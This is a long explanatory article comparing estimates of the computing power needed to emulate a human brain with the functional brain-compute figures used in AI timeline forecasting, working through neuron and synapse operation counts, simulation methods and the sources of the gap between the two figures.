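# The computing power needed to emulate a brain compared with the brain estimates used in AI forecasting

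## Emulating a brain and matching what it does

Neuroscientists, computer scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters have estimated the computing power of the human brain many times, in two different senses. The first is the computation needed to reproduce a brain's activity, meaning which cells fire, when, and how they affect their neighbours. The second is enough computation to do the brain's job, such as following a conversation or writing a program, by any method. Writers use the same unit and often the same name for both, although the usual figures differ by at least a factor of a thousand.

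A pocket calculator shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose its chip has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock cycles to add two numbers. A program that emulates the chip by updating every transistor in every cycle makes five million updates to get the sum, while a laptop that adds them directly performs one operation. An engineer looking for a fault in the chip needs those updates, but someone who only wants the sum doesn't.

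Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains into software, make a similar point about programs that imitate old computers. Such a program can use the processor it runs on to do the old computer's arithmetic, but it may have to model the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Nobody yet knows how much of the brain would need to be modelled in that kind of detail.

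### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives most of its signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. If incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect in a single number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think lasting changes in them underlie learning and memory.

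Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10^14 to 10^15, or between one thousand and twelve thousand per neuron. How often neurons fire is less certain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists earlier authors who assumed averages of ten or a hundred spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers 0.1 to 1 in his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Multiplying that rate by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second, and many estimates of the brain's computing power start from a product like this.

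Besides sending spikes, neurons release slower chemical signals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and some connect through direct electrical junctions. Non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part in processing. A model that has to include all of this needs far more computing power than one that can leave it out.

### Units, and the difference between training and running

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second, so a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. In 2020, Carlsmith put the V100, a processor that then cost about $10,000, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

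Numbers this large are easiest to compare by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten. For example, 10^18 is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) larger than 10^15.

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store data and move it to the right place in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so a machine with the right number of FLOP/s may still be unable to do the work.

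Engineers train a machine learning model by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers. The total FLOP this takes is the training compute. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference, and the FLOP this takes is the inference compute. The two can differ greatly. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

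Both brain figures are estimates of the computing power needed to run a system. They exclude the resources needed to train an AI system or to scan a brain and fit a model to the measurements.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal processes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

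They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. In a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, Max Schons, who led the survey, extends the idea to large language models in general, calling them "in a sense" brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

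The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also define it formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. A rule f turns that state and the input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

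An emulation can't be expected to match a brain's behavior exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might well have done.

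The computing power an emulation needs depends a good deal on the chosen level of detail. The state x could be a list of voltages, one per neuron, or it could include the concentration of every relevant molecule in every part of every cell. The emulation requirement, meaning the FLOP/s needed to run an emulation of a human brain in real time, therefore has a separate figure for each level.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the survey, proposes requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must have nearly all the neurons, a wiring diagram accurate to the individual synapse, a variety of cell types, and a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes. Each neuron must be at least a point neuron, a model with no spatial structure. The survey counts a model as "whole brain" at 90 per cent of the neurons, while the website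 requires 95 per cent of the neurons and of the brain's volume. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how faithful it is must be measured separately.

Neuroscientists commonly use "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a numerical brain model, including models that would qualify as emulations under these definitions.

### What a functional estimate covers

Carlsmith instead asked whether the brain gives evidence that some number of FLOP/s, F, is enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He defined a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. Another is taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee would. His question does not cover whether the computer is conscious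 or is the same person as some particular human.

A functional estimate is the FLOP/s thought sufficient to match the brain's task performance, whatever goes on inside the machine. Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He reached this view mainly by estimating the computing power needed to model the brain mechanisms that seem to matter for performance. A functional estimate can therefore rest on a count of neurons and synapses, as an emulation requirement does, but the two differ in the standard the model has to meet.

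The 10^15 figure assumes that somebody has the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. By contrast, Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a team could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, provided that the team had a complete record of the brain's parts and knew the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. On that view, the additional computation in an emulation is partly a substitute for theory, because the builders don't have to work out which of the brain's activity is needed for intelligence.

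### The size of the gap

The functional figure in the table comes from Carlsmith. Zanichelli and colleagues give the figure of 10^19 on their website for a human-scale model, and the other figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). All are for one human brain in real time.

| What the computer does | FLOP/s | Multiple of the functional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the brain's task performance by any method | about 10^15 | 1 |
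| Runs a network of simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Runs a human-scale model with simple electrical neurons | about 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Tracks the electrical state of many segments of every neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Also tracks the small molecules involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 10 billion |

If Carlsmith is right, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could keep pace with a person. The same machine would need about 17 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity with the spiking network, nearly four months with the segmented electrical model, and about three centuries with the metabolic model.

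The 2008 roadmap also contains an entry of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is likely to cause confusion. The entry is for a model that groups the brain's neurons into 100 million populations. Because the model doesn't represent individual neurons, it doesn't qualify as even a minimal brain emulation. Its agreement with Carlsmith's figure is therefore no evidence that an emulation would need as little computing power as matching what the brain does.

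Confusing the two figures leads to sizeable errors. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known predictions about AI on when computers would match the brain's processing power, and some later models of AI timelines use a brain-based figure as an input. Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the processing power a dollar buys was growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. At those rates, a forecaster who used 10^18 when the relevant figure was 10^15 would predict the arrival of affordable hardware 11 to 19 years too late. Someone who planned an emulation around 10^15 would have only a thousandth of the computing power needed for even the simple spiking network.

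The gap also matters for which route to human-level AI is likely to take fewer resources, copying a brain or building a system that does the same work in its own way. The figures in the table suggest that a system built from scratch would need less computing power to run. They don't show whether anyone can find such a system, or what resources the search would take.

### Enough is not the same as the least possible

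Neither figure measures what the brain "really" computes. As far as anyone knows, the brain does not carry out floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates do not assume it does. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to, which makes little sense until the questioner says what the number is for. He finds at least four things people might mean by the brain's FLOP/s equivalent, and sees difficulties with each.

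The same comparison explains why a sufficient amount is not a minimum. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to build a bridge across that river. A better design might need half as many, but we couldn't find that out by counting the bricks in the old one. Carlsmith's 10^15 is likewise meant as an amount that is probably large enough. There is some reason to think a more efficient method exists, because evolution had to work within limits on the brain's volume and energy use and could never redesign it from scratch. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least some tasks that take up most of the brain's resources and for which its methods are close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks, a sufficient amount would not be far above the minimum.

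The lower figures may not be enough for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed to run a given model. But 10^18 FLOP/s is enough only if simple spiking neurons capture everything that matters, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows what level of detail is necessary. They estimate the computing power needed for two models, the more detailed of which divides each neuron into five electrical segments. Both models leave out long-term changes at synapses, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories.

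## Counting the operations in a simulated brain

Modellers calculate the computing power an emulation needs by multiplying three numbers: how many components the model has, how many times a second the computer updates each one, and how many FLOP each update takes. If the model has several kinds of component, such as neurons and synapses, they calculate each kind separately and add the results. For example, a million synapses updated a thousand times a second, at ten FLOP per update, require 10^10 FLOP/s.

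The cost of an update depends on the equations. One of the simplest neuron models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron in which only the voltage, v, changes. The voltage drifts towards a resting value, v_rest, and rises when a current, I, flows in. When it crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. For each time step the computer calculates

v_new = v + k(v_rest − v + R × I)

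where R is the electrical resistance of the membrane and k depends on the length of the step and the speed of the drift. The computer can work out k in advance, so a step takes two multiplications and three additions or subtractions, or five FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom quote the same cost, five FLOP per simulated millisecond, from a 2004 comparison of neuron models by Eugene Izhikevich. In that comparison the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how charged atoms flow through channels in the membrane, costs 1,200 FLOP per millisecond.

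These operation counts cover only the body of the neuron. For 10^11 neurons, they come to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s with the simple model and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with Hodgkin–Huxley. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, so a model that also updates every synapse at every step can require far more computation than either total.

### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom made this calculation at several levels of detail. The table lists their inputs for three of these levels and compares the product with the total they published.

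| Level | Components | Updates per second | FLOP per update | Product | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 10^3 | 10 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The roadmap's inputs for the spiking network multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total of 10^18. The printed total would be right for 10^14 synapses, which is at the low end of published counts, but the roadmap lists 10^15. The possible error matters little for the roadmap's purpose, since Sandberg and Bostrom describe their inputs as debatable order-of-magnitude estimates. But correcting it would widen the gap between this total and the functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10,000.

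The electrophysiology level is a compartment model, which divides each neuron into connected segments with their own voltages. Modellers try to keep the segments short enough that the voltage hardly differs between neighbours. In a heavily branched neuron, this can mean segments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough estimate of the number of segments. With 10^4 segments in each of 10^11 neurons, their total is 10^15 segments.

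The units here are also inconsistent. The roadmap gives 10^3 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, which would make the total 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed 10^22 requires 10^3 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step. An appendix to the roadmap estimates only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same number of Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. It treats Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 FLOP per second. The corrected estimate is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so a highly detailed electrical model needs far more computing power than the spiking network, although the uncorrected number makes them look about equal.

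The metabolome level adds the concentrations of 100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that updating one concentration takes as much computation as updating a whole electrical compartment, and they update both 10,000 times a second. Chemical processes inside neurons run on timescales from less than a millisecond to weeks, so a program that updated the slow ones less often would need fewer operations than the table shows.

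The time step matters as much as the equations. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cautious modeller should assume a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, because some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which spikes arrive. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, open in about 0.1 milliseconds. The spiking network in the table uses steps of one millisecond, and shortening them to 0.1 milliseconds would require ten times as many operations.

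### The 2025 count

Zanichelli and colleagues used more recent methods to estimate the computation needed for two models. Both are clock-driven simulations, which update every neuron and synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and decays after each spike. In the more detailed model, each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and each synapse draws on a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, so the synapse can weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy activity.

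*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author used an AI model for the writing and the rough calculations, gives the total for the more detailed model as 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, with synapses responsible for 98 per cent. The post puts the human brain at 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons. Dividing the totals by these counts gives the cost of each component, and the whole calculation is then:

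- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10,000 steps per second × about 8 FLOP = about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × about 3.4 × 10^6 FLOP/s each = about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Simulating a neuron takes about 680 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment. This is plausible, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The total is about 14,000 times the functional estimate in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

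The same survey gives a range of 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond per neuron for the simpler model.

| | Simpler model | More detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments |
| Synapse | Response rises and decays | Response also depends on recent use |
| All neurons, FLOP/s | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | about 3 × 10^17 |
| All synapses, FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^18 for each FLOP per update | about 1.4 × 10^19 |

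Even if updating a synapse took a single FLOP, the synapses in the simpler model would need at least 500 times as many FLOPs as the neurons. Reducing the computation per neuron would therefore have almost no effect on the total. A large reduction requires simpler synapses, fewer updates or fewer synapses. An event-driven simulation, for example, updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

Because synapses account for most of the operations, the total also depends heavily on how many there are. The count of 170 trillion is about 2,000 per neuron. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 simulation with an average of 600 synapses per neuron and says the real number is five to ten times higher, or 3,000 to 6,000. That would raise the total to between 2 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, it would be about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

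Schons also estimates that an "uncomplicated" neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, or roughly 10^17 to 10^18 for the whole brain. His range is close to the computation needed for a five-compartment neuron without its synapses. In a clock-driven simulation, 2,000 synapses at 8 FLOP each would add 160 million FLOP/s per neuron. A per-neuron figure that leaves out synapses can therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more.

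Zanichelli and colleagues warn that researchers have published much less about how much computation synapse models need than about how much neuron models need. The 8 FLOP per update, the most important input, is therefore one of the least studied.

An early measurement suggests that real programs can need much more computing power than such a count implies. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer, in which each synapse had three changing quantities. They divide the machine's rated capacity by the number of synapses to get 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so running in real time would have taken about 6 million FLOP/s of rated capacity per synapse, compared with 80,000 in the 2025 count. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because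 rated capacity includes time when the processors are waiting for data, and the 2006 figure also covers the computation for the neurons. Still, a count of the operations in a model's equations is closer to a lower limit on the computing capacity the model needs than to an estimate of it.

### Learning and other omissions

Both 2025 models leave out long-term plasticity (lasting changes at synapses), glia, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that can change how whole networks of neurons behave. Schons argues that a viable emulation must include plasticity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones, and says no existing brain model has all of them.

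Plasticity is the easiest of these to estimate in FLOP, at least roughly, because it happens mainly at synapses. Each extra FLOP per synapse per step adds 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s to the 2025 total, an increase of about 12 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a single weight per synapse is too simple, and that models with a handful of changing quantities cover most of what experimenters have observed. If a learning rule added four such quantities and each took four FLOP to update, the total would roughly triple, to 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Some detailed models of the chemistry behind plasticity include more than 30 substances. Assuming four FLOP per substance as well, such a model would need about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

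Simulating learning need not take so much computation, however, because much of it is slow. The changes in gene expression that long-term plasticity requires take minutes to hours, so a program need not recalculate them every tenth of a millisecond. If it updated a slow process once a second, each update could use 80,000 FLOP per synapse before the process required as much computation as signalling does in the 2025 count. Plasticity could therefore increase the total computation by anything from a small percentage to a factor of ten or more, depending on how many of the relevant reactions are fast.

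A harder problem is that nobody knows the right rules for plasticity. Existing models reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in particular ways in the laboratory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that these models may not hold for the activity of a living brain. Checking is difficult because the methods sharp enough to image every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to look at the same synapse twice. The post argues that a brain model with fixed weights might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the likely result to a severely confused person with amnesia.

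### The dispute over how much detail is enough

Attendees at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect that a spiking network would be enough, perhaps with membrane states and some chemical concentrations added. Clow (2010), in *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, had a "gut instinct" that an emulation would need to include at least the shapes that important proteins take inside the cell, though he joked about the evidence for it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulation at that level would require 10^27 FLOP/s, which is 100 million times the product of their inputs for the spiking network.

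Much of the argument concerns dendrites, the branches of a neuron. Experiments have shown that signals can interact within them, so that parts of a single neuron behave like small neural networks. A point neuron can't reproduce this directly. Yamazaki, who worked on a detailed simulation of mouse cortex, told Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, that he believes in biophysically detailed models because "God is in the details".

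A model can sometimes drop most of the biophysics and keep the behaviour. In the 2004 comparison, Izhikevich's own two-variable model could produce 21 features of real neurons' firing for 13 FLOP per millisecond, while Hodgkin–Huxley produced 19 for 1,200. The saving may be smaller in practice, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond for accurate results. They also report a view that two to five compartments are enough to model dendrites in many situations, but mention that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

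How much this affects the total depends on the number of compartments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a multi-compartment model needs roughly 100 times as much computation as a point neuron. In the 2025 count, a hundredfold increase in the computation for simple neurons would barely change the total, because synapses account for most of it. The neurons would need as much computation as the synapses only if each had about 230 compartments. With the roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron, they would need far more.

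The same post distinguishes signalling from learning. It argues that signalling seems robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas drugs, lack of sleep and even a change to one amino acid in an enzyme can affect memory or thinking. Small chemical differences might therefore matter more for how synapses change than for how they transmit signals. The evidence is suggestive at best. A brain that copes with the loss of some tissue might not cope with a small error in every neuron. A drug that impairs memory shows that chemistry affects learning, but a model might capture the effect by adjusting one number in its learning rule, without tracking the molecules. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in synaptic plasticity, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions.

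Counting operations can't show how detailed a brain emulation must be. A modeller chooses the equations first and then counts the operations needed to run them, so the total describes that model whether or not it behaves like a brain. The spiking network's low total therefore isn't evidence that simulating spikes is enough, nor does the total for modelling proteins show that they are necessary.

Simulating the same piece of brain at several levels of detail could help show how much detail is needed. Sandberg and Bostrom propose treating the most detailed version as a gold standard and simplifying it until the results change noticeably. But the gold standard has to match real tissue and cover enough simulated time to be useful. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while the opening of an ion channel or the binding of a signalling molecule often takes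 milliseconds or more.

Small animals offer a more direct test. Schons describes a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 simple neurons, connected as they are in the real brain. It predicted activity during feeding and grooming reasonably well, which suggests that simple neurons are enough for some behaviour. However, the researchers silenced most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not learn.

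The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. Schons blames a shortage of data for setting the models' parameters, though the models might instead be too simple. The best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes at a time. Even a model that matches the recorded activity can have the wrong parameters, because different sets of parameters can produce similar activity. To tell a model with too little detail from one with the wrong parameters, researchers would need to measure more parameters directly, or disturb individual neurons and check whether the model responds as the animal does.

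## Where the gap between the two figures comes from

The clock-driven count of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is about 14,000 times the functional estimate of 10^15. Most of the difference comes from how often the computer does arithmetic at each synapse. A clock-driven simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith relies mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which models the brain's mechanisms. These estimates usually allow a few operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, which happens only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.

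The table puts both calculations in the same form, assuming 170 trillion synapses and one spike per second at each.

| | Functional estimate | Clock-driven emulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1 |
| Calculations per synapse per second | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| FLOP per calculation | about 6 | about 8 | 1.4 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 14,000 |

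Six FLOP per spike is the value that makes the first column total 10^15. Carlsmith chose 10^15 as a best guess within a range of 10^13 to 10^17, which corresponds to 1 to 100 FLOP for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach synapses every second. At 0.1 spikes per second, the same total would allow about 60 FLOP per spike. The emulation would then do 100,000 times as many calculations at each synapse, each with about a seventh as much arithmetic. At either spike rate, the frequency of the calculations accounts for at least four orders of magnitude of the gap.

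### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

A simulation doesn't have to update idle synapses. In the more detailed of the two 2025 models, three quantities change at each synapse: the resources it has left, the fraction of them that the next spike will use, and the current it passes to the receiving neuron. Between spikes, each one moves back towards a resting value at an exponentially slowing rate. If a quantity starts at q and rests at q_rest, its value after a time t is

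q_rest + (q − q_rest) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets the speed of the return. An event-driven program can therefore record when the last spike arrived, ignore the synapse until the next one, and then calculate its current state in a single step. This doesn't make the model any less detailed. The formula gives the exact solution of the equations that a clock-driven program approximates with thousands of small steps.

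The single step takes more arithmetic than a small one. A 2026 memo, the forum post that also gives the clock-driven total, counts about 75 FLOP for the three exponentials, 6 for the changes the spike causes, 2 for delivering the current and roughly 10 for bookkeeping, and rounds the sum to 100. An AI model wrote most of the appendix that contains this count. Readers can check the list of operations, but the total has no independent support, and the appendix itself states that no published source gives an explicit figure per spike.

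With that figure, and with the five-compartment neurons unchanged, the count becomes:

- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × about 100 FLOP = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- Neurons: about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as before
- Total: about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The computation per synapse falls 800-fold, from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100. The total falls only about 44-fold, because the program still solves the neurons' equations at every time step, which now takes about 95 per cent of the computation.

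Zanichelli and colleagues expect a larger reduction, writing that the total drops by "several orders of magnitude" even if the detailed neurons keep their fixed time steps. That is hard to reconcile with the computing requirements that the memo takes from their data for each component. Even if the synapses needed no computation, the neurons would still require 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total could fall at most 47-fold.

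They also warn that the advantage may shrink in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates, because the program must manage many events at once. Leaving aside that overhead, the saving is fairly robust to changes in firing rate. The total would be about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s at ten spikes per second and 2 × 10^18 at a hundred, which is still one-seventh of the clock-driven figure. The synapses would need as much computation as in the clock-driven case only if each received 800 spikes per second.

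### Simplifying the neurons and synapses

Simpler neuron models barely reduce the clock-driven total, but they reduce the event-driven total by a much larger fraction. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which brings the event-driven total to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 20 times the functional estimate. This total is the sum of the survey's range for neurons and the memo's count for synapses, not a published estimate.

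| Calculation | FLOP/s | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-driven synapses, five-compartment neurons | 1.4 × 10^19 | |
| Event-driven synapses, five-compartment neurons | 3.2 × 10^17 | 44 times |
| Event-driven synapses, point neurons | about 2 × 10^16 | 16 times |
| Functional estimate | about 10^15 | 20 times |

The share of the gap attributed to each change depends on the order in which a modeller makes them. Switching to point neurons first would leave the total near 1.4 × 10^19, and event-driven synapses would then reduce it about 700-fold. The simulation method therefore accounts for between 1.6 and 2.8 of the four orders of magnitude, and the detail in the neurons accounts for at most 1.2.

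Most of the remaining factor of 20 comes from detail in the synapses. The simplest models in the survey give each synapse a fixed weight, so a spike causes an immediate jump in the receiving neuron's input. At one multiplication and one addition per spike, all the synapses together would need 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With point neurons, the whole brain would need between 7 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as the functional estimate.

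An efficient program running a very simplified copy of the brain would need about 10^15 FLOP/s. Such a model could still qualify as a minimal brain emulation, though perhaps a very poor one, since it ignores the gradual response of real synapses and the effects of recent use. The calculation shows that simplification and efficient programming can produce the full gap of four orders of magnitude, even if the program still works the way the brain does.

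### Details that would remove the saving

Event-driven simulation saves computation only if nothing at the synapse needs constant updating. Some learning rules meet that condition, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which changes a synapse according to the order of spikes and so requires computation only when there is a spike. At 100 FLOP per synapse once a second, this adds 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That would hardly affect the total for the model with detailed neurons but would nearly double the total for the one with point neurons.

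Other rules depend on the calcium that enters the receiving side of a synapse, and its concentration changes continuously. The memo estimates that tracking calcium at every time step would roughly double the arithmetic per synapse in a clock-driven simulation, adding about 8 FLOP per step. It suggests that 100 updates a second might be enough, which would add 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Capturing how calcium rises over about a millisecond might require 1,000 updates a second, which would add 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, over four times the event-driven total for everything else. At 10,000 updates a second, calcium alone would require as much computation as the original clock-driven model.

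Neurons with hundreds of compartments would also cancel the saving. Event-driven methods help less here because the voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously. So the saving from a better simulation method depends partly on the biology, particularly on how much of what happens between spikes a faithful model has to follow.

### Kurzweil's pair of figures

In 2005, Kurzweil proposed a similar pair of figures but explained the gap differently. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022), he thought that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to match the function of every brain region, while an emulation would need about 10^19. He thought emulating a particular person might require reproducing the complex interactions inside dendrites and other parts of the neuron, and he allowed about 1,000 calculations for these each time a synapse was active.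 A program that only had to match what a brain region did could leave these interactions out.

For his emulation figure, Kurzweil also assumed that each of 10^14 synapses could act once every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. This gives 2 × 10^16 synaptic events per second, which he rounded to 10^16 and multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^19. Using an average of one spike per second would have given 10^17.

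Kurzweil's method and the 2025 count both reach totals of around 10^19, but for different reasons. Kurzweil's assumptions imply 200,000 calculations per second at each synapse, from 200 events with 1,000 calculations each. The 2025 count has 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, from 10,000 updates with 8 FLOP each. The similar totals are weak evidence that either estimate is right, especially as Kurzweil's "calculations" aren't necessarily FLOP.

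In the book's epilogue, which is on its website as *SingularityisNear Epilogue*, Kurzweil combines the two figures into a single range, describing human brains as "each limited to" 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second. This makes the range look like uncertainty about one quantity, although its two ends are estimates of different quantities.

### A deep network for a single neuron

More recent research supports Kurzweil's view that a lot happens inside a neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London gave many different patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a large branching cell found in the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict from the same patterns when the modelled neuron would fire, to the nearest millisecond. The paper later became the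 first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. Imitating the pyramidal neuron accurately took a network with five to eight layers. Much of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the part of the dendrite around them is already active. Imitating the modelled neuron without these receptors took a network with only a single layer between input and output.

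One of the successful networks had seven layers of 128 units. Passing signals between neighbouring layers takes at least 6 × 128 × 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 200,000 FLOP. Doing this every millisecond requires 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s, about 60 times as much as a five-compartment neuron. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The actual requirement would be higher, because this estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the incoming spikes and to combine each unit's inputs over a stretch of recent time.

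If an emulation needed a network of this kind for every neuron, it would lose all the computation saved by event-driven synapses. If matching human performance required predicting every neuron's spikes to the millisecond, and no other method could do this with less computation, the functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would be too low by a factor of more than 10,000.

The actual requirement may be lower, because multiplying by 86 billion treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with a few short dendrites. Counting only the other fifth would reduce the total to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

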